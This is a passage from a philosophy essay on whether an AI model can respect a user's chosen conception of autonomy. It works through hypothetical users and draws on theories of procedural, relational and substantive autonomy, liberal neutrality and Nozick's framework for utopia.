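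Christensen finds something perverse in Connie's averaging, because the more likely she thinks the conciliatory view is to be correct, the less confidence the averaging gives her in it. The assistant's calculation is similar, since the more it relies on Ana's choice of the relational conception, the more reason it has, on that conception, to discount her choice. This is less strange in Ana's case, because whether a conception is correct and whether she chose it autonomously are separate questions. The assistant's calculation conflates them by treating her authority as evidence for the conception.

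### Changing the setting later

A conception could also determine whether a later attempt by Ana to change her choice counts. Suppose that the assistant judges each attempt by the conception currently in force, and that nothing else in her life changes. Her table shows that she can move from the procedural conception to either of the others, and from the substantive one to the relational one but not back to the procedural one. Under the relational conception, no change counts, so she has to keep it until her husband gives up control of the money. Ben, by contrast, couldn't leave the procedural conception for as long as the assistant kept steering him.

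These results are strange for a proposal meant to put users in charge. Ana would be stuck with a conception of autonomy under which her choice of it was not autonomous, because rejecting it would not count as autonomous either.

Political constitutions often avoid this kind of problem by having separate rules for amendments. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) define a constitution as two voting rules, possibly identical, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first rule. They call a constitution self-stable if the society wouldn't vote to change it under its own rules, and argue that only self-stable constitutions will last. They prove that every society in their model has at least one self-stable constitution, but that some societies have none that uses the same rule for both purposes.

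An example shows why a separate rule for changing the voting rule can help. Three flatmates have to settle how many votes it takes to adopt a house rule. Two of them prefer one vote, then two, then three. The third prefers two, then one, then three. Suppose changing the number takes the same number of votes as adopting a house rule. If one vote is enough, the third flatmate raises it to two on her own. If two are needed, the other two lower it to one. If three are needed, all three want to lower it. So none of the three numbers lasts. But if adopting a house rule takes one vote and changing that number takes two, the third flatmate can't change it alone and the others don't want to.

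The designer could likewise set one standard for Ana's everyday instructions and another for changing her conception of autonomy. For example, the assistant could accept any change she asks for on two separate days. She could then leave the relational conception whenever she liked, but her husband could also keep pressing her until she had asked twice.

Self-stability is a fact about what people would vote for, so it can explain why an arrangement lasts without showing that the arrangement is right. Ana's procedural setting would probably last because she doesn't want to change it, but her sister already knew that. If Ana were stuck with the relational conception, her setting would last whether or not she wanted it to, so it wouldn't be self-stable.

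### When every conception accepts the pick

The objection has no practical force for Chen, because whatever he picks is acceptable under all three conceptions, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on the chosen conception to confirm its own selection. Ana and Ben have no option that is acceptable under all three. Ana comes closest, since the substantive and relational conceptions are each acceptable picks for her under two of the three.

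This agreement covers only the conceptions on the menu. A strongly substantive theory restricts what people may autonomously choose, so an assistant using one might reject a choice of Chen's that the three on the menu accept. A designer can therefore produce agreement by leaving out demanding theories, or prevent it by adding them. The company would also be relying on its own rule that agreement among these three is enough, so Chen's choice would still not be the final justification. But nobody who accepts any of the three has grounds to complain that Chen's choice wasn't autonomous.

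Chen's pick makes little difference while his life is going well, but that may change. Suppose Chen picks the relational conception and, two years later, loses his job and comes to depend on a partner who controls the household's money. He tells the assistant to follow his partner's wishes and never to suggest alternatives. The three conceptions may now have different implications for his instruction, much as they did for Ana's. But the assistant already has Chen's pick, which he made before he depended on anyone and which was acceptable under all three conceptions at the time.

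This is probably the best use for the menu. People who are doing well could decide how they want an assistant to treat them if things go badly, as some patients write instructions for their future care. The regress objection doesn't prevent the assistant from accepting Chen's original pick, though a further argument would have to show that it still binds him two years later. The objection returns if he tries to change it. Suppose that, now dependent on his partner, he asks the assistant to switch to the procedural conception. The conceptions no longer agree, because the new pick counts under the procedural one, provided that nobody pressed him into it, but not under the relational one. The assistant then has to decide whether to follow his original pick or his new one.

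## Does honouring the choice already adopt a procedural conception?

To decide between Chen's old pick and his new one, the assistant needs a rule about which picks to honour. The simplest rule is to honour any pick that the user understood and made without pressure or manipulation. According to claim 6, a company that uses this rule has already adopted the procedural conception, even though its menu lists two others.

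Honouring the choice does closely resemble adopting a procedural conception. Freyenhagen's *Autonomy's Substance* quotes Gerald Dworkin's remark that, on Dworkin's theory, an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". Christman also accepts that people may be autonomous in wanting subservient, demeaning or even evil ways of life. The company is similarly permissive about conceptions of autonomy, and will apply even one on which Ana isn't autonomous.

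People who hold a rival conception have reason to complain about this. Suppose Ana's sister agrees with Benson that a person who thinks herself unfit to answer for her actions does not govern herself. The company points out that this view is on the menu. But the assistant applies it only to users who pick it, and the women the sister worries about most are probably the least likely to pick it.

However, the inference in claim 6 is doubtful. The company honours users' choices whatever their content, but it may not be applying the procedural conception, because procedural theories aren't the only ones that leave people free to choose anything.

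### What a scheme can be neutral about

Freyenhagen finds that philosophers use "content-neutral" in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, a theory is neutral if it rules out no outcome. Mill's theory fails this test because it implies that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery. A stronger sense also covers people's reasons. A theory on which parents can autonomously disinherit their children, but not out of mere dislike, would be neutral about outcomes but not about reasons. The judge in the English case Re T (1992) was neutral about reasons too when he said that a patient with mental capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". In the strongest sense, a theory must also avoid norms about the abilities and procedures that autonomy requires.

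The menu isn't strictly neutral even about outcomes, because it has only three items. If Ana asked the assistant to use whatever conception her husband holds, the company would have to refuse or add a fourth item. Within the menu, though, the company is neutral about both outcomes and reasons. It would honour Ana's choice of the procedural conception whether she made it because she found the arguments convincing or because that option was at the top of the list.

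Freyenhagen argues that no theory can be neutral in the strongest sense. Dworkin requires critical reflection, an ability with standards a person can fail to meet. His requirement of procedural independence likewise depends on norms about which influences are acceptable. Even a ban on obvious inconsistency is open to dispute, because someone who really ought both to look after his sick mother and to join the resistance faces an inconsistency that isn't due to bad deliberation.

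Choosing a public procedure also means favouring some values over others. First-past-the-post elections tend to produce a decisive result and make it clear whom to hold accountable, while proportional representation makes parliament match the votes more closely. Similarly, if courts could settle disputes by trial or by combat, someone who preferred combat would reveal a good deal about his views on justice, even if he claimed to have none.

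A proceduralist might reply that her norms are only about good reasoning, while substantive theories have norms about how to live. Freyenhagen answers that reasonable people also disagree about what counts as evidence and about where ethics begins.

His argument supports the earlier point that a designer can't say what makes a choice "properly made" without taking a side. For example, the assistant has to decide how much Ana must understand before she picks. Telling her that critics think the procedural conception fails women in her position may steer her away from it, but not telling her may withhold the fact most relevant to her.

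But the argument also weakens claim 6. If every theory has norms about the person choosing, finding such norms in the company's scheme doesn't show that the scheme is procedural, because that depends on which norms they are.

### Limits on the choice and conditions on the chooser

Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, says that strongly substantive theories limit autonomous choices directly, while weakly substantive theories limit them indirectly. Suppose that, on one theory, Adam and Eve are autonomous only as long as they don't eat from a certain tree. This limits their choices directly. On another theory, they are autonomous only if they can appreciate the reasons for and against eating. This limits their choices indirectly, because they can autonomously eat or abstain as long as they have that ability.

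Theories whose limits are all indirect can therefore honour any content, as procedural theories do. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, a contribution to a symposium that discussed Westlund's theory, Benson (2011) says that his own conception, for example, leaves room for people whose view of their worth isn't liberal or egalitarian, and allows them to take part autonomously in relationships that are far from ideal. So Ana's pick doesn't fail Benson's test merely because she ranks her wishes below her husband's. She could do this and still think herself competent to explain and defend the ranking. Her pick fails if she also thinks that her own account of it isn't worth hearing. That seems likely, given her low opinion of her standing, but the assistant would have to find out.

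Some critics think Benson's condition is too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people who have fully absorbed oppressive norms are often very confident answering for themselves by those norms. If Ana is one of these people, Benson's condition would let her pick any of the three conceptions.

Westlund would ask whether Ana is disposed to answer challenges to her choice. Suppose her sister asks why she wants an assistant that never speaks up. Ana's choice passes if she considers the question and gives reasons of her own, even if her sister is unconvinced, but it fails if she can only repeat what her husband thinks. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, adopts this condition as part of a procedural theory and agrees that people don't meet it if their justifications always rely on someone else's conclusions. Benson doubts that the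 condition is purely formal, because anyone who applies it needs norms about which challenges are legitimate.

The assistant could challenge Ana itself. In the same symposium, Christman remarks that if the point of answering is to give people's values a better foundation, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. He raises this as a difficulty for Westlund, since answering a machine need not involve any relation to another person. Natalie Stoljar worries instead that people in oppressive circumstances may rarely be challenged. They may therefore never use the disposition to answer, or even develop it, and perhaps nobody has ever asked Ana to explain herself either.

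Stoljar's own standard is harder for Ana to meet. Khader (2020) lists Stoljar among the philosophers who would reject a conception of autonomy that counted a woman as autonomous in endorsing wives' submission. Knutzen groups Stoljar's early theory with those that require people to be able to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to their choices. If Ana picks the procedural conception because she believes nobody should question a wife's decisions, her choice probably fails this standard, since her upbringing seems to have left her unable to see what is wrong with that belief. A woman who picked it because Dworkin had convinced her might meet the standard.

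The range of options matters too. Discussing Joseph Raz's view that autonomy requires adequate options, Stoljar says that even educated women's autonomy would be compromised if they could only become nuns or wives. A menu with three items doesn't give Ana adequate options if she has no realistic alternative to deferring to her husband.

On Oshana's theory, which Walsh classes as strongly substantive and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats separately, Ana's pick fails whatever it is, because her husband controls the money. Walsh quotes Oshana's claim that "a person who abdicates his choices is not fully autonomous", even if he can still choose. Picking a conception need not be an abdication, however, so the claim may not limit the choice as directly as it seems to. A woman with her own salary and equal control of the accounts keeps both whichever conception she picks, provided she can change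 the setting later. Oshana could honour any of her three picks without accepting that a life of servitude is autonomous.

A company could therefore adopt any of these conditions and still let the users who met them pick whatever they liked:

| The company honours any pick by a user who understood the menu, was under no pressure, and | Type of scheme | Ana's pick |
|---|---|---|
| meets no further condition | Procedural | Counts |
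| thinks herself competent to answer for it | Indirectly substantive | Doubtful |
| is disposed to answer challenges to it | Relational, though Westlund also calls it formal | Counts if she gives reasons of her own |
| can recognise the norms that apply to it | Indirectly substantive | Probably doesn't count |
| has power over her own affairs | Relational | Doesn't count |

Claim 6 is therefore false if a designer can define "properly made" however they like. It is true of the simplest scheme, which checks only whether the user understood the choice and was free from pressure. That scheme is procedural because it sets no further conditions, not because it accepts any of the three conceptions, which the other schemes also do.

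Freyenhagen thinks that, at least when a theory of autonomy determines who gets the full set of liberal rights, we should ask whether reasonable people could accept its norms, rather than whether it is content-neutral. He counts people as reasonable if they are open to argument and have discussed the matter freely and at length. Some direct limits on what people can autonomously agree to might pass this test. Caps on the interest that lenders may charge have broad political support, and Germany's constitution voids agreements not to join a union. Freyenhagen interprets both as limits of this kind. A requirement to follow a particular method of deliberation might do worse, because some religious communities value passive openness to God.

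On this proposal, the company's scheme could be procedural and still acceptable to people who reject the procedural conception. Benson's followers might not mind a procedural check if it only determined who could use a settings page. They would probably object if it also meant that Ana never heard about the savings account.

### Choices that bind without being autonomous

A defender of the menu could reject premise 2 and argue that the assistant must respect Ana's choice for some other reason, just as the receptionist must respect her choice of dentist.

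The best candidate for this reason is Ana's right to decide. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguishes four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character derived from that condition, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. A person can have some of these without the others. Ana may have the capacity and the authority without actually governing herself or meeting the ideal.

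Premise 2 requires Ana to have been governing herself when she chose. But when a company tells its assistant to respect Ana's autonomy, it may mean her authority to govern herself. A country can be sovereign even if it governs itself badly and does whatever a powerful ally wants. If Ana's authority is similar, the assistant respects her autonomy by following her choice, whether or not she was governing herself when she made it. This also answers the earlier worry that a choice that binds for some other reason might have nothing to do with autonomy.

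Knutzen discusses Feinberg's comparison of people with states and suggests that personal sovereignty need not be absolute, since national sovereignty isn't either. Competent adults may be protected only by a strong presumption against interference. Knutzen also distinguishes respecting people's right to make their own choices from admiring how well they make them. Ana's sister could think Ana chose badly and still owe her respect for her right to choose.

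Even some defenders of substantive theories could accept this. In the 2011 symposium, James Rocha discusses Dave Chappelle's sketch character Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist who doesn't know he is black. Suppose Bigsby learns the truth but can't give up his values, which now imply that he is worth less than other people. Rocha doesn't think someone like this is autonomous. But he thinks others should reason with Bigsby rather than coerce or brainwash him, because Bigsby is capable of autonomy and respect should depend on that capability.

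By this standard, the company could be wrong to override Ana's pick even if the pick wasn't autonomous. However, Rocha thinks that respecting Bigsby includes trying to talk him out of his views. This kind of respect protects Ana from force and manipulation, but she wants protection from a sentence about a savings account.

The pick might also bind because Ana is responsible for it. Knutzen argues that autonomous people are responsible for their choices, but people may also be responsible for choices that aren't autonomous. According to *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's theory, being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. On this view, the company could tell Ana's sister that Ana was responsible for the silence. But the company is also responsible for what its assistant does, and Ana's responsibility for her pick doesn't by itself justify the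 silence.

Another defence of honouring Ana's choice is that she knows her life best. She knows what happens at home when she mentions money, and which questions she would find intrusive. This is a good reason to give her choice some weight, even if her upbringing shaped it. But her choice also depends on a view of what self-government requires, and knowing her marriage well doesn't make her an expert on that. And if her choice counts because she is well informed, better information could outweigh it, so her choice wouldn't be decisive.

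The dentist example suggested another reason to honour Ana's choice, which is that nobody has a better claim to make it. This explains why her husband and the company may not replace her choice with their own, but it doesn't settle which message the assistant should follow when her standing order conflicts with her late-night question about money.

These defences may also make the menu largely unnecessary. If Ana's choice of conception binds the assistant because the decision is hers, so should her instruction about the finances, at least where her own money is concerned. The assistant could then obey her without considering what autonomy requires, and picking the procedural conception would change almost nothing. The other two conceptions would still be useful as permissions. By picking the substantive one, Ana would invite the assistant to question her orders, as someone might ask a friend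 to nag her about smoking. But she would have the same right to withdraw the invitation later by telling the assistant to stop.

### The threshold of competence

Not everyone who presses a button can have a right to decide. The company wouldn't honour a choice made by a toddler playing with his mother's phone or by someone delirious with fever, so it needs a threshold of competence.

Much can depend on this threshold in English law. The judge in Re T called a competent patient's right to choose absolute, but Freyenhagen points out that Miss T did not have it, because she lacked the capacity to decide. He finds it ironic that judges tend to affirm the right most strongly in such cases. The right is not absolute even for competent patients, since mental health legislation in England and Wales allows doctors to treat them against their will if a mental disorder of the relevant kind puts them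 at sufficient risk of harming themselves.

The company could use Uma Narayan's low standard as its threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and isn't subject to outright coercion. Ana meets this standard. If the company also required users to think themselves competent to answer for their choices, she might not qualify, and if it required real control over money, she wouldn't. These requirements would bring back Benson's and Oshana's conditions as tests of who has the right to choose. Freyenhagen says that a standard so demanding that people had to weigh all the relevant information, including future consequences, for every decision would impose an examined life on them.

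A defender of the menu can reply that philosophers who disagree about autonomy might still agree about the threshold. Rocha would probably deny that Ana is autonomous, but he wouldn't want anyone to coerce her. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a minimal conception like Narayan's may be acceptable for questions about paternalism and the state, although most feminist theorists think it overlooks the effects of oppression. The company could therefore use a low threshold without claiming that everyone above it chooses autonomously. Benson's followers could accept that Ana has the right to decide but deny that she decided autonomously, so the company wouldn't be committed to the procedural conception. This is the best reply to premise 2, and it also avoids claim 6.

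But this agreement is mainly about interference. Narayan wanted to limit when the state may override people's choices. Someone can agree that nobody should take over Ana's accounts for her own good and still think that her assistant should tell her what is in them. Oshana doesn't always accept even the limit on interference. Walsh quotes her view that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy. To justify the assistant's silence, the company would have to defend a broader right than the one these philosophers are most likely to agree on.

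It could argue that Ana has more say over her own assistant than over her sister or the state. If a client tells her accountant to stop raising a subject, he normally should. But if he thinks the arrangement could ruin her, he may refuse to work on those terms, and whether he should depends on what he owes her besides obedience. The threshold doesn't answer that question, because it determines only whether Ana is competent to give instructions.

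### Relational sovereignty

Some designers already want to treat the authority to choose as more basic than autonomy. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* analyses 90 papers on assistive technology from 2011 to 2025 and finds that researchers often equated autonomy with doing things without help. For example, a smartwatch system meant to promote children's autonomy reduced their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred support. The paper proposes relational sovereignty instead, which is the recognised authority to choose whether to act alone or with others, and on what terms. It recommends that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?"

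Someone can have or lack this authority whether she acts alone or with help. If institutions let people with a chronic illness rest without losing future support, those who step back are alone on their own terms. Users who don't speak in social virtual reality may be alone because the platform favours voices, and they can't negotiate that. In another study, people who stutter designed features for video meetings, including a signal that they hadn't finished speaking. They would still depend on others to wait, but on terms they had helped to set. Families who wait months for an insurer to approve a child's device depend on the insurer's terms.

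The paper extends this authority to deciding what counts as success, which it calls telic sovereignty. Ana's choice of conception seems to be an example, because she would be deciding what counts as respecting her. The paper also gives a reason to be wary of competence tests. Disabled students in a university makerspace found that some of their projects were considered too risky unless they had relationships with clinicians. A competence test on a settings page could become a similar barrier.

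Still, the framework needs a threshold for when a person can set her own terms, and its definition of relational sovereignty doesn't include one. The smartwatch designers should have taken the children's preferences seriously, but few parents would let a six-year-old set all the terms. The paper discusses competence "on one's own terms", but uses the phrase to mean achieving goals that matter to the user. A person can be competent in that sense only after someone has accepted her authority to set the goals.

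Ana's case also raises a problem about recognition. The paper describes sovereignty as a power that other people and the surrounding infrastructure uphold. Her husband sets the terms on which they share money, so she seems to lack this power. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* similarly argues that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on whether others recognise her as having equal authority, and that she must be able to share this authority with them. Ana could therefore let her husband control the finances without giving up her autonomy, but only if he recognises that the control was partly hers to give.

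The company has to decide which kind of authority it is relying on. If Ana's right to decide doesn't depend on anyone recognising it, her choice binds the assistant now, even though her husband controls the money. If she has authority only when the people around her uphold it, the assistant can't rely on her choice yet. It would have a reason to help her gain that authority first, perhaps by telling her about the savings account.

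## Can any starting conception be neutral?

The company has to settle whose picks it will honour before anyone picks, and according to premise 5, whoever settles this makes the decisive selection. A designer could dispute that this selection is decisive. Bringing the coin to a football match doesn't let the referee choose who wins the toss, because the coin favours neither team. Similarly, if a starting conception favoured none of the conceptions on the menu, the designer would still have selected it, but Ana's pick would be decisive.

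Whether a starting conception can be neutral like the coin depends on what counts as favouring one conception over another. Political philosophers have long argued about what counts as favouring, because many liberals think the state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good (their views about what makes a life worth living). *Procedural Autonomy and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005) points out that this dispute has the same structure as the dispute over whether anyone can define autonomy without building in particular values.

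### Four kinds of neutrality

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes neutrality of aim, justification and effect, and adds neutrality of treatment, which he thinks other writers have neglected. He is writing about states and conceptions of the good, but his definitions also fit a company that offers users a menu of conceptions of autonomy. The verdicts below assume that the company uses a simple check, which a choice passes if the user understood the menu and nobody pressured or manipulated her.

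| Kind of neutrality | A policy violates it if | Can Ana's menu satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | the state adopts it in order to make some conception more or less successful | Yes |
| Justification | the basic reason for it involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception | Only if the company doesn't defend its check as a test of autonomy |
| Effect | it makes some conception more or less successful, compared with a suitable baseline, and no other policy does the same for its rivals | No |
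| Treatment | it accommodates some conceptions more than others | Yes for the options, but not for the check |

The company can easily satisfy neutrality of aim. If it adopts the simple check because the check is cheap to automate, it isn't trying to win users over to the procedural conception. Its justification is also neutral, because it doesn't depend on which conception is best. Patten thinks these standards are too easy to meet. A government might establish the majority's church only because this makes citizens more willing to accept the state's authority, without any view about whether the church's teachings are true. Its aim and justification would be neutral, but most people would say that it had taken sides.

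If the company chooses a check because it is cheap, it also has no answer to premise 2, since a low cost is no reason to believe that the picks the check accepts are autonomous. To defend the check as a test of autonomy, the company must claim that understanding and freedom from pressure are enough, which Benson and Oshana deny. It can avoid this claim in Chen's case, because his picks count as autonomous under all three conceptions. In Ana's case, it must give up either the neutral justification or the claim that her pick was autonomous.

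No check could be neutral in effect. Patten says a conception can succeed by gaining adherents or by becoming easier to live by, and any check will influence both. If the company required users to control their own money, for example, Ana couldn't have any of the three conceptions applied to her. To equalize these effects, the company would have to push users towards whichever conceptions other users had neglected. Patten doesn't think liberals should worry about unequal effects, since even basic legal freedoms make it harder for dull ways of life to keep their followers.

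Neutrality of treatment concerns what a state provides, not the results. A philanthropist funding two projects can give them equal sums or whatever amounts would make them equally successful. Patten's kind of neutrality resembles giving equal sums. In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. If softball is popular and only a handful of people want cricket, the cricketers may never manage a proper game, but the authority has treated both sports alike.

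The options on the menu can meet this standard. The company can describe each conception at similar length, make each equally easy to select, and apply the same check whichever one the user picks. If few users choose the relational conception, its supporters are in the same position as the cricketers. They have a better complaint about the check, because the company offers three conceptions but uses the test of only one, the procedural conception, to decide whose choice counts.

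Patten describes several ways for a state to treat people neutrally, which suggest alternatives to the simple check. A state can stay out of people's affairs and apply only general rules, as when it separates itself from all churches. A company that did the same would honour every tap on the screen, including one that Ana's husband made while she slept. A state can also support each group in its own way, with a skateboard park for some people and a swimming pool for others. A company could similarly judge each pick by the conception picked, but then dominated people could not pick the relational conception, even though they are the people its supporters most want to protect.

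The fire service is a more promising model. A city that protects a synagogue from fire isn't favouring Judaism, because it protects everyone's buildings and everyone values the service. The simple check might be similar, since most substantive theories also require a decent procedure and Oshana also requires competence. But on these theories a decent procedure or competence is only necessary for autonomy, whereas the company treats passing its check as sufficient. By accepting Ana's pick because it passed the check, the company implies that a pick needs nothing else to count, whereas a city that sends a fire engine to a synagogue doesn't imply that the synagogue needs nothing else.

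Thomas Nagel objected that John Rawls's original position, an imagined standpoint for choosing principles of justice, presupposes an individualistic view on which the best thing for a person is to pursue his own path unimpeded. Patten avoids this objection by admitting that his own account of neutrality rests on a value that isn't neutral, which he calls fair opportunity for self-determination. A country can likewise stay neutral in a dispute for partisan reasons, such as keeping a third country's friendship. The company could admit that its menu rests on the value of autonomy. But its users disagree about what autonomy is, so they wouldn't yet know from this admission what they would be accepting.

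### Autonomy as a second-order value

Ben Colburn thinks that autonomy, properly defined, is a value that anyone can promote without favouring a way of life. He defines it as deciding for oneself what makes a life valuable and living by that decision. In *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, Colburn (2010) tries to reconcile the claim that the state should promote autonomy with anti-perfectionism, the view that the state shouldn't promote any value.

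Colburn's argument depends on how people specify values. Someone who says that only playing Bach's cello suites flawlessly matters has specified exactly what to aim for. Someone who says that satisfying desires matters has left a blank, which Colburn calls a variable, because we have to know what a person desires before we can tell what would be good for her. If she wants tea, tea fills the blank, but that doesn't mean tea itself is what matters. Someone who says that people should follow their parents' values leaves a different sort of blank, which only another set of values can fill. Colburn calls a value second-order if specifying it leaves this second sort of blank, and first-order if it doesn't.

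On Colburn's definition, autonomy is second-order because the blank stands for whatever the person herself has decided is valuable. A state can promote it without taking a view on whether she should play the cello. He contrasts it with the ideal of constantly questioning one's motives, as Socrates did, which is first-order because it prescribes a particular way of life. Since anti-perfectionists almost always complain about states promoting first-order values, Colburn interprets their principle as a ban on promoting only those values. On this interpretation, a state can promote autonomy without violating the principle.

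Ana's menu seems to have the same form. The company tells its assistant to apply whichever conception of autonomy the user chooses.

Porter (2011), in *Colburn on Anti-Perfectionism and Autonomy*, replies that a value can leave part of its content open and fix the rest. If someone says that a good life consists in following your parents' values and enjoying pleasure, your parents' values determine part of what a good life is, but pleasure is required regardless. Porter calls this a second-order value with first-order characteristics.

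He argues that anti-perfectionists should object to promoting such values too. Suppose a dictator believes in bracing early-morning runs, and his state forces everyone to run with a smile because "what is valuable is joyfully to follow the values of the Great Leader". This value is second-order, since the leader's opinions supply its content, but that won't reassure people who dislike governments imposing a way of life. They object to the state using its power against what citizens themselves value, whatever the logical form of the state's reasons.

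Porter then argues that autonomy is also a value of this mixed kind. Living by one's own judgments is worth promoting only if the person hasn't been manipulated into them, is minimally rational, and doesn't face forced choices, so a full specification of autonomy must include these conditions. Joseph Raz, whose account is close to Colburn's, also requires adequate options. Each of these conditions counts as valuable whatever the person thinks of it. Porter concludes that a state promoting autonomy promotes some fixed content, so it can't also be anti-perfectionist in the sense most liberals intend.

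Colburn had considered a similar worry, about the invented value of living as a slave except on one day a year, when one does as one thinks best. He answered that anti-perfectionists can oppose such values case by case, and that only a commitment to autonomy makes anti-perfectionism credible. Porter thinks anti-perfectionism could also rest on respecting autonomy rather than promoting it. If Colburn is right that it can't, the two claims may conflict.

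Jonathan Quong makes the related criticism that autonomy is just as controversial as the ideals the state is supposed to avoid promoting. Colburn answers in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (2012) that favouring only autonomy is as close as anyone can get to complete anti-perfectionism. This is more modest than a claim of neutrality, and Porter's argument doesn't refute it.

### Conditions for a valid pick

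Porter's argument applies easily to the assistant. If the company honours a choice only when the user is minimally rational, isn't manipulated and has adequate options, the starting conception has content that Ana didn't supply.

A strict reading of these conditions would bring back Benson's or Oshana's requirements, for example by treating Ana's low opinion of herself as a failure of minimal rationality. The least demanding reading would leave something like the procedural conception.

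Removing the fixed content wouldn't guarantee neutrality either. Porter points out that making someone follow the Pope's values against her will could count as promoting a purely second-order value. Similarly, if an assistant applied whatever conception of autonomy Ana's husband holds, its rule would have no fixed content, but Ana would have no say in which conception it used.

Rudisill (2012), in *Avoiding the Whiff of Paradox in the Liberal Promotion of Autonomy*, objects that Colburn's position is either too restrictive or too permissive. Colburn (2012) denies this in *Autonomy-minded Anti-perfectionism*. Whoever is right about the state, someone designing a check on users' choices can make either mistake. A demanding check excludes Ana, and a lenient one accepts Gita's choice, which a hypnotist planted.

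Porter's distinction between promoting and respecting autonomy suggests a more limited use for the conditions. They could restrict the company's own conduct instead of judging Ana's choice, so that its assistant may not manipulate her or hide an option from her. This still isn't neutral, but hardly any user would want the company to permit such conduct. The restriction doesn't cover manipulation by somebody else, so the company would still need a standard for cases like Gita's.

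### Users who don't value autonomy

Another complaint is that a scheme built on autonomy suits only people who care about autonomy. Rawls, William Galston and Chandran Kukathas have all said something like this about liberal states. In *Forbidden Ways of Life*, Colburn (2008) thinks the complaint rests on a confusion between valuing autonomy and having it. A monk may believe that nothing matters except obeying God and his abbot. He doesn't value autonomy, but if he reached this view for himself and lives by it, he is autonomous. A state can promote his autonomy without trying to make him care about it.

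The monk could also use the menu. He might pick the procedural conception and then tell the assistant to do whatever the abbot says.

Colburn accepts a stronger version of the complaint. He imagines Ms X, whose culture gave her a strict and repressive upbringing and who says she wouldn't have it any other way. A state committed to autonomy will leave her alone, but it will also make sure children learn about different ways of life. Nobody could then grow up as she did, so in effect the state rules out her way of life.

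He defends the state partly by arguing that nobody could have chosen Ms X's way of life, since it includes having had no alternatives as a child. He admits that this won't impress Ms X, who thinks her life is good whether or not anyone can choose it. His main defence is that liberals take her complaint seriously only because they think people should be able to live by their own values, which is also a reason to educate children for autonomy. If parents want to keep their children ignorant of alternatives, he puts the children first because they are more vulnerable and have more to lose.

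Reading the menu is a small education of this kind. A woman who has never wondered whether her deference is really her own will wonder once she reads the three descriptions. Colburn's main defence works less well here, because the woman is an adult and there may be no child whose future is at stake. Even if the company let her skip the menu, the assistant would still either mention her savings or not, so it would need a conception that she hadn't chosen.

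### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known defence of letting people choose within an arrangement they didn't choose. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) summarises his thought experiment. You imagine a world and its inhabitants, and anyone in it may leave for another world or create a new one without expense or effort. People keep moving until some worlds are stable, meaning roughly that nobody in them can imagine an alternative they would rather live in.

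Nozick proposed a society of many voluntary communities, in which anyone can pursue an ideal but nobody can impose it on others. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he doubted anyone could design the ideal society even if there were one, so his framework protects people's ability to join different communities. A designer who doesn't know which conception of autonomy is correct can make the same case for offering users a menu of conceptions, with the starting conception as the framework.

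The comparison also shows where people could disagree about the framework. Nozick hoped that a minimal state could provide the framework, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*. Kukathas denies that the two are equivalent, as Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports. Nozick later held that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. The nearest equivalent for the menu is a check that nobody has forced or deceived the user.

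Oshana would want more than this, and the thought experiment partly supports her. It assumes that people can leave without difficulty or loss, so everyone in it has real power to walk away from those around them. Ana can change a setting in seconds, but she can't easily leave a husband who controls all the money, so a right to leave gives her much less power than she would have in the imagined worlds.

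Nozick's framework also seems to favour people who like choosing. Someone who enjoys comparing communities will do well in it, but a community whose members don't think of belonging as a choice may struggle once they all know they can leave. Galston says that many cultures "do not place a high value on choice", and Kukathas says that choice may be "quite valueless" in some people's lives. Both are criticising autonomy-based liberalism, but the point also applies to a framework based on exit.

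A defender of Nozick could borrow Colburn's example of a monk, who can join a strict order and never think about leaving. The example shows that the framework has room for people who don't value choice, but not that it suits them as well as it suits people who do. The same is true of the menu. Suppose a user thinks her elders should decide how an assistant treats her. She can get roughly what she wants by picking the procedural conception and telling the assistant to follow their instructions, but to do so she has to make a decision she thinks belongs to them.

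### From neutrality to public justification

Joel Anderson's work suggests that the company shouldn't look for a neutral standard. In *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014), he compares being autonomous with being able to drive a car, since both are statuses that people claim and that others grant or contest. On his view, people who argue about the criteria for autonomy are arguing about the merits of different regimes, rather than about what autonomy is at its core. A regime is a package of thresholds, entitlements, regulations, values and institutions.

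Anderson distinguishes neoliberal, solidaristic and perfectionist regimes of autonomy, which differ in what a person needs to count as autonomous and in what she gains by doing so. These regimes conflict over policies such as physician-assisted suicide and financial support for older people. He concludes that nobody can justify a criterion of autonomy without also defending the regime it belongs to.

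A regime includes both the company's check and what the assistant does once a user has passed it. Understanding the menu and being free from pressure may be enough for Ana to turn off reminders, but not enough for the assistant to keep quiet about her having no savings. Similarly, a society can require more of bus drivers than of cyclists without having discovered what the ability to control a vehicle really is.

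On this approach, the company has to tell Ana's sister what its check is and defend it and its consequences, using reasons that people with different conceptions of autonomy can assess. It doesn't have to convince her that the check is neutral. It could ask, for example, whether reasonable people would accept the norms behind the check, as Freyenhagen proposes. Premise 5 would still hold, because the company would still make the selection, but it would take responsibility for the selection instead of attributing it to Ana.

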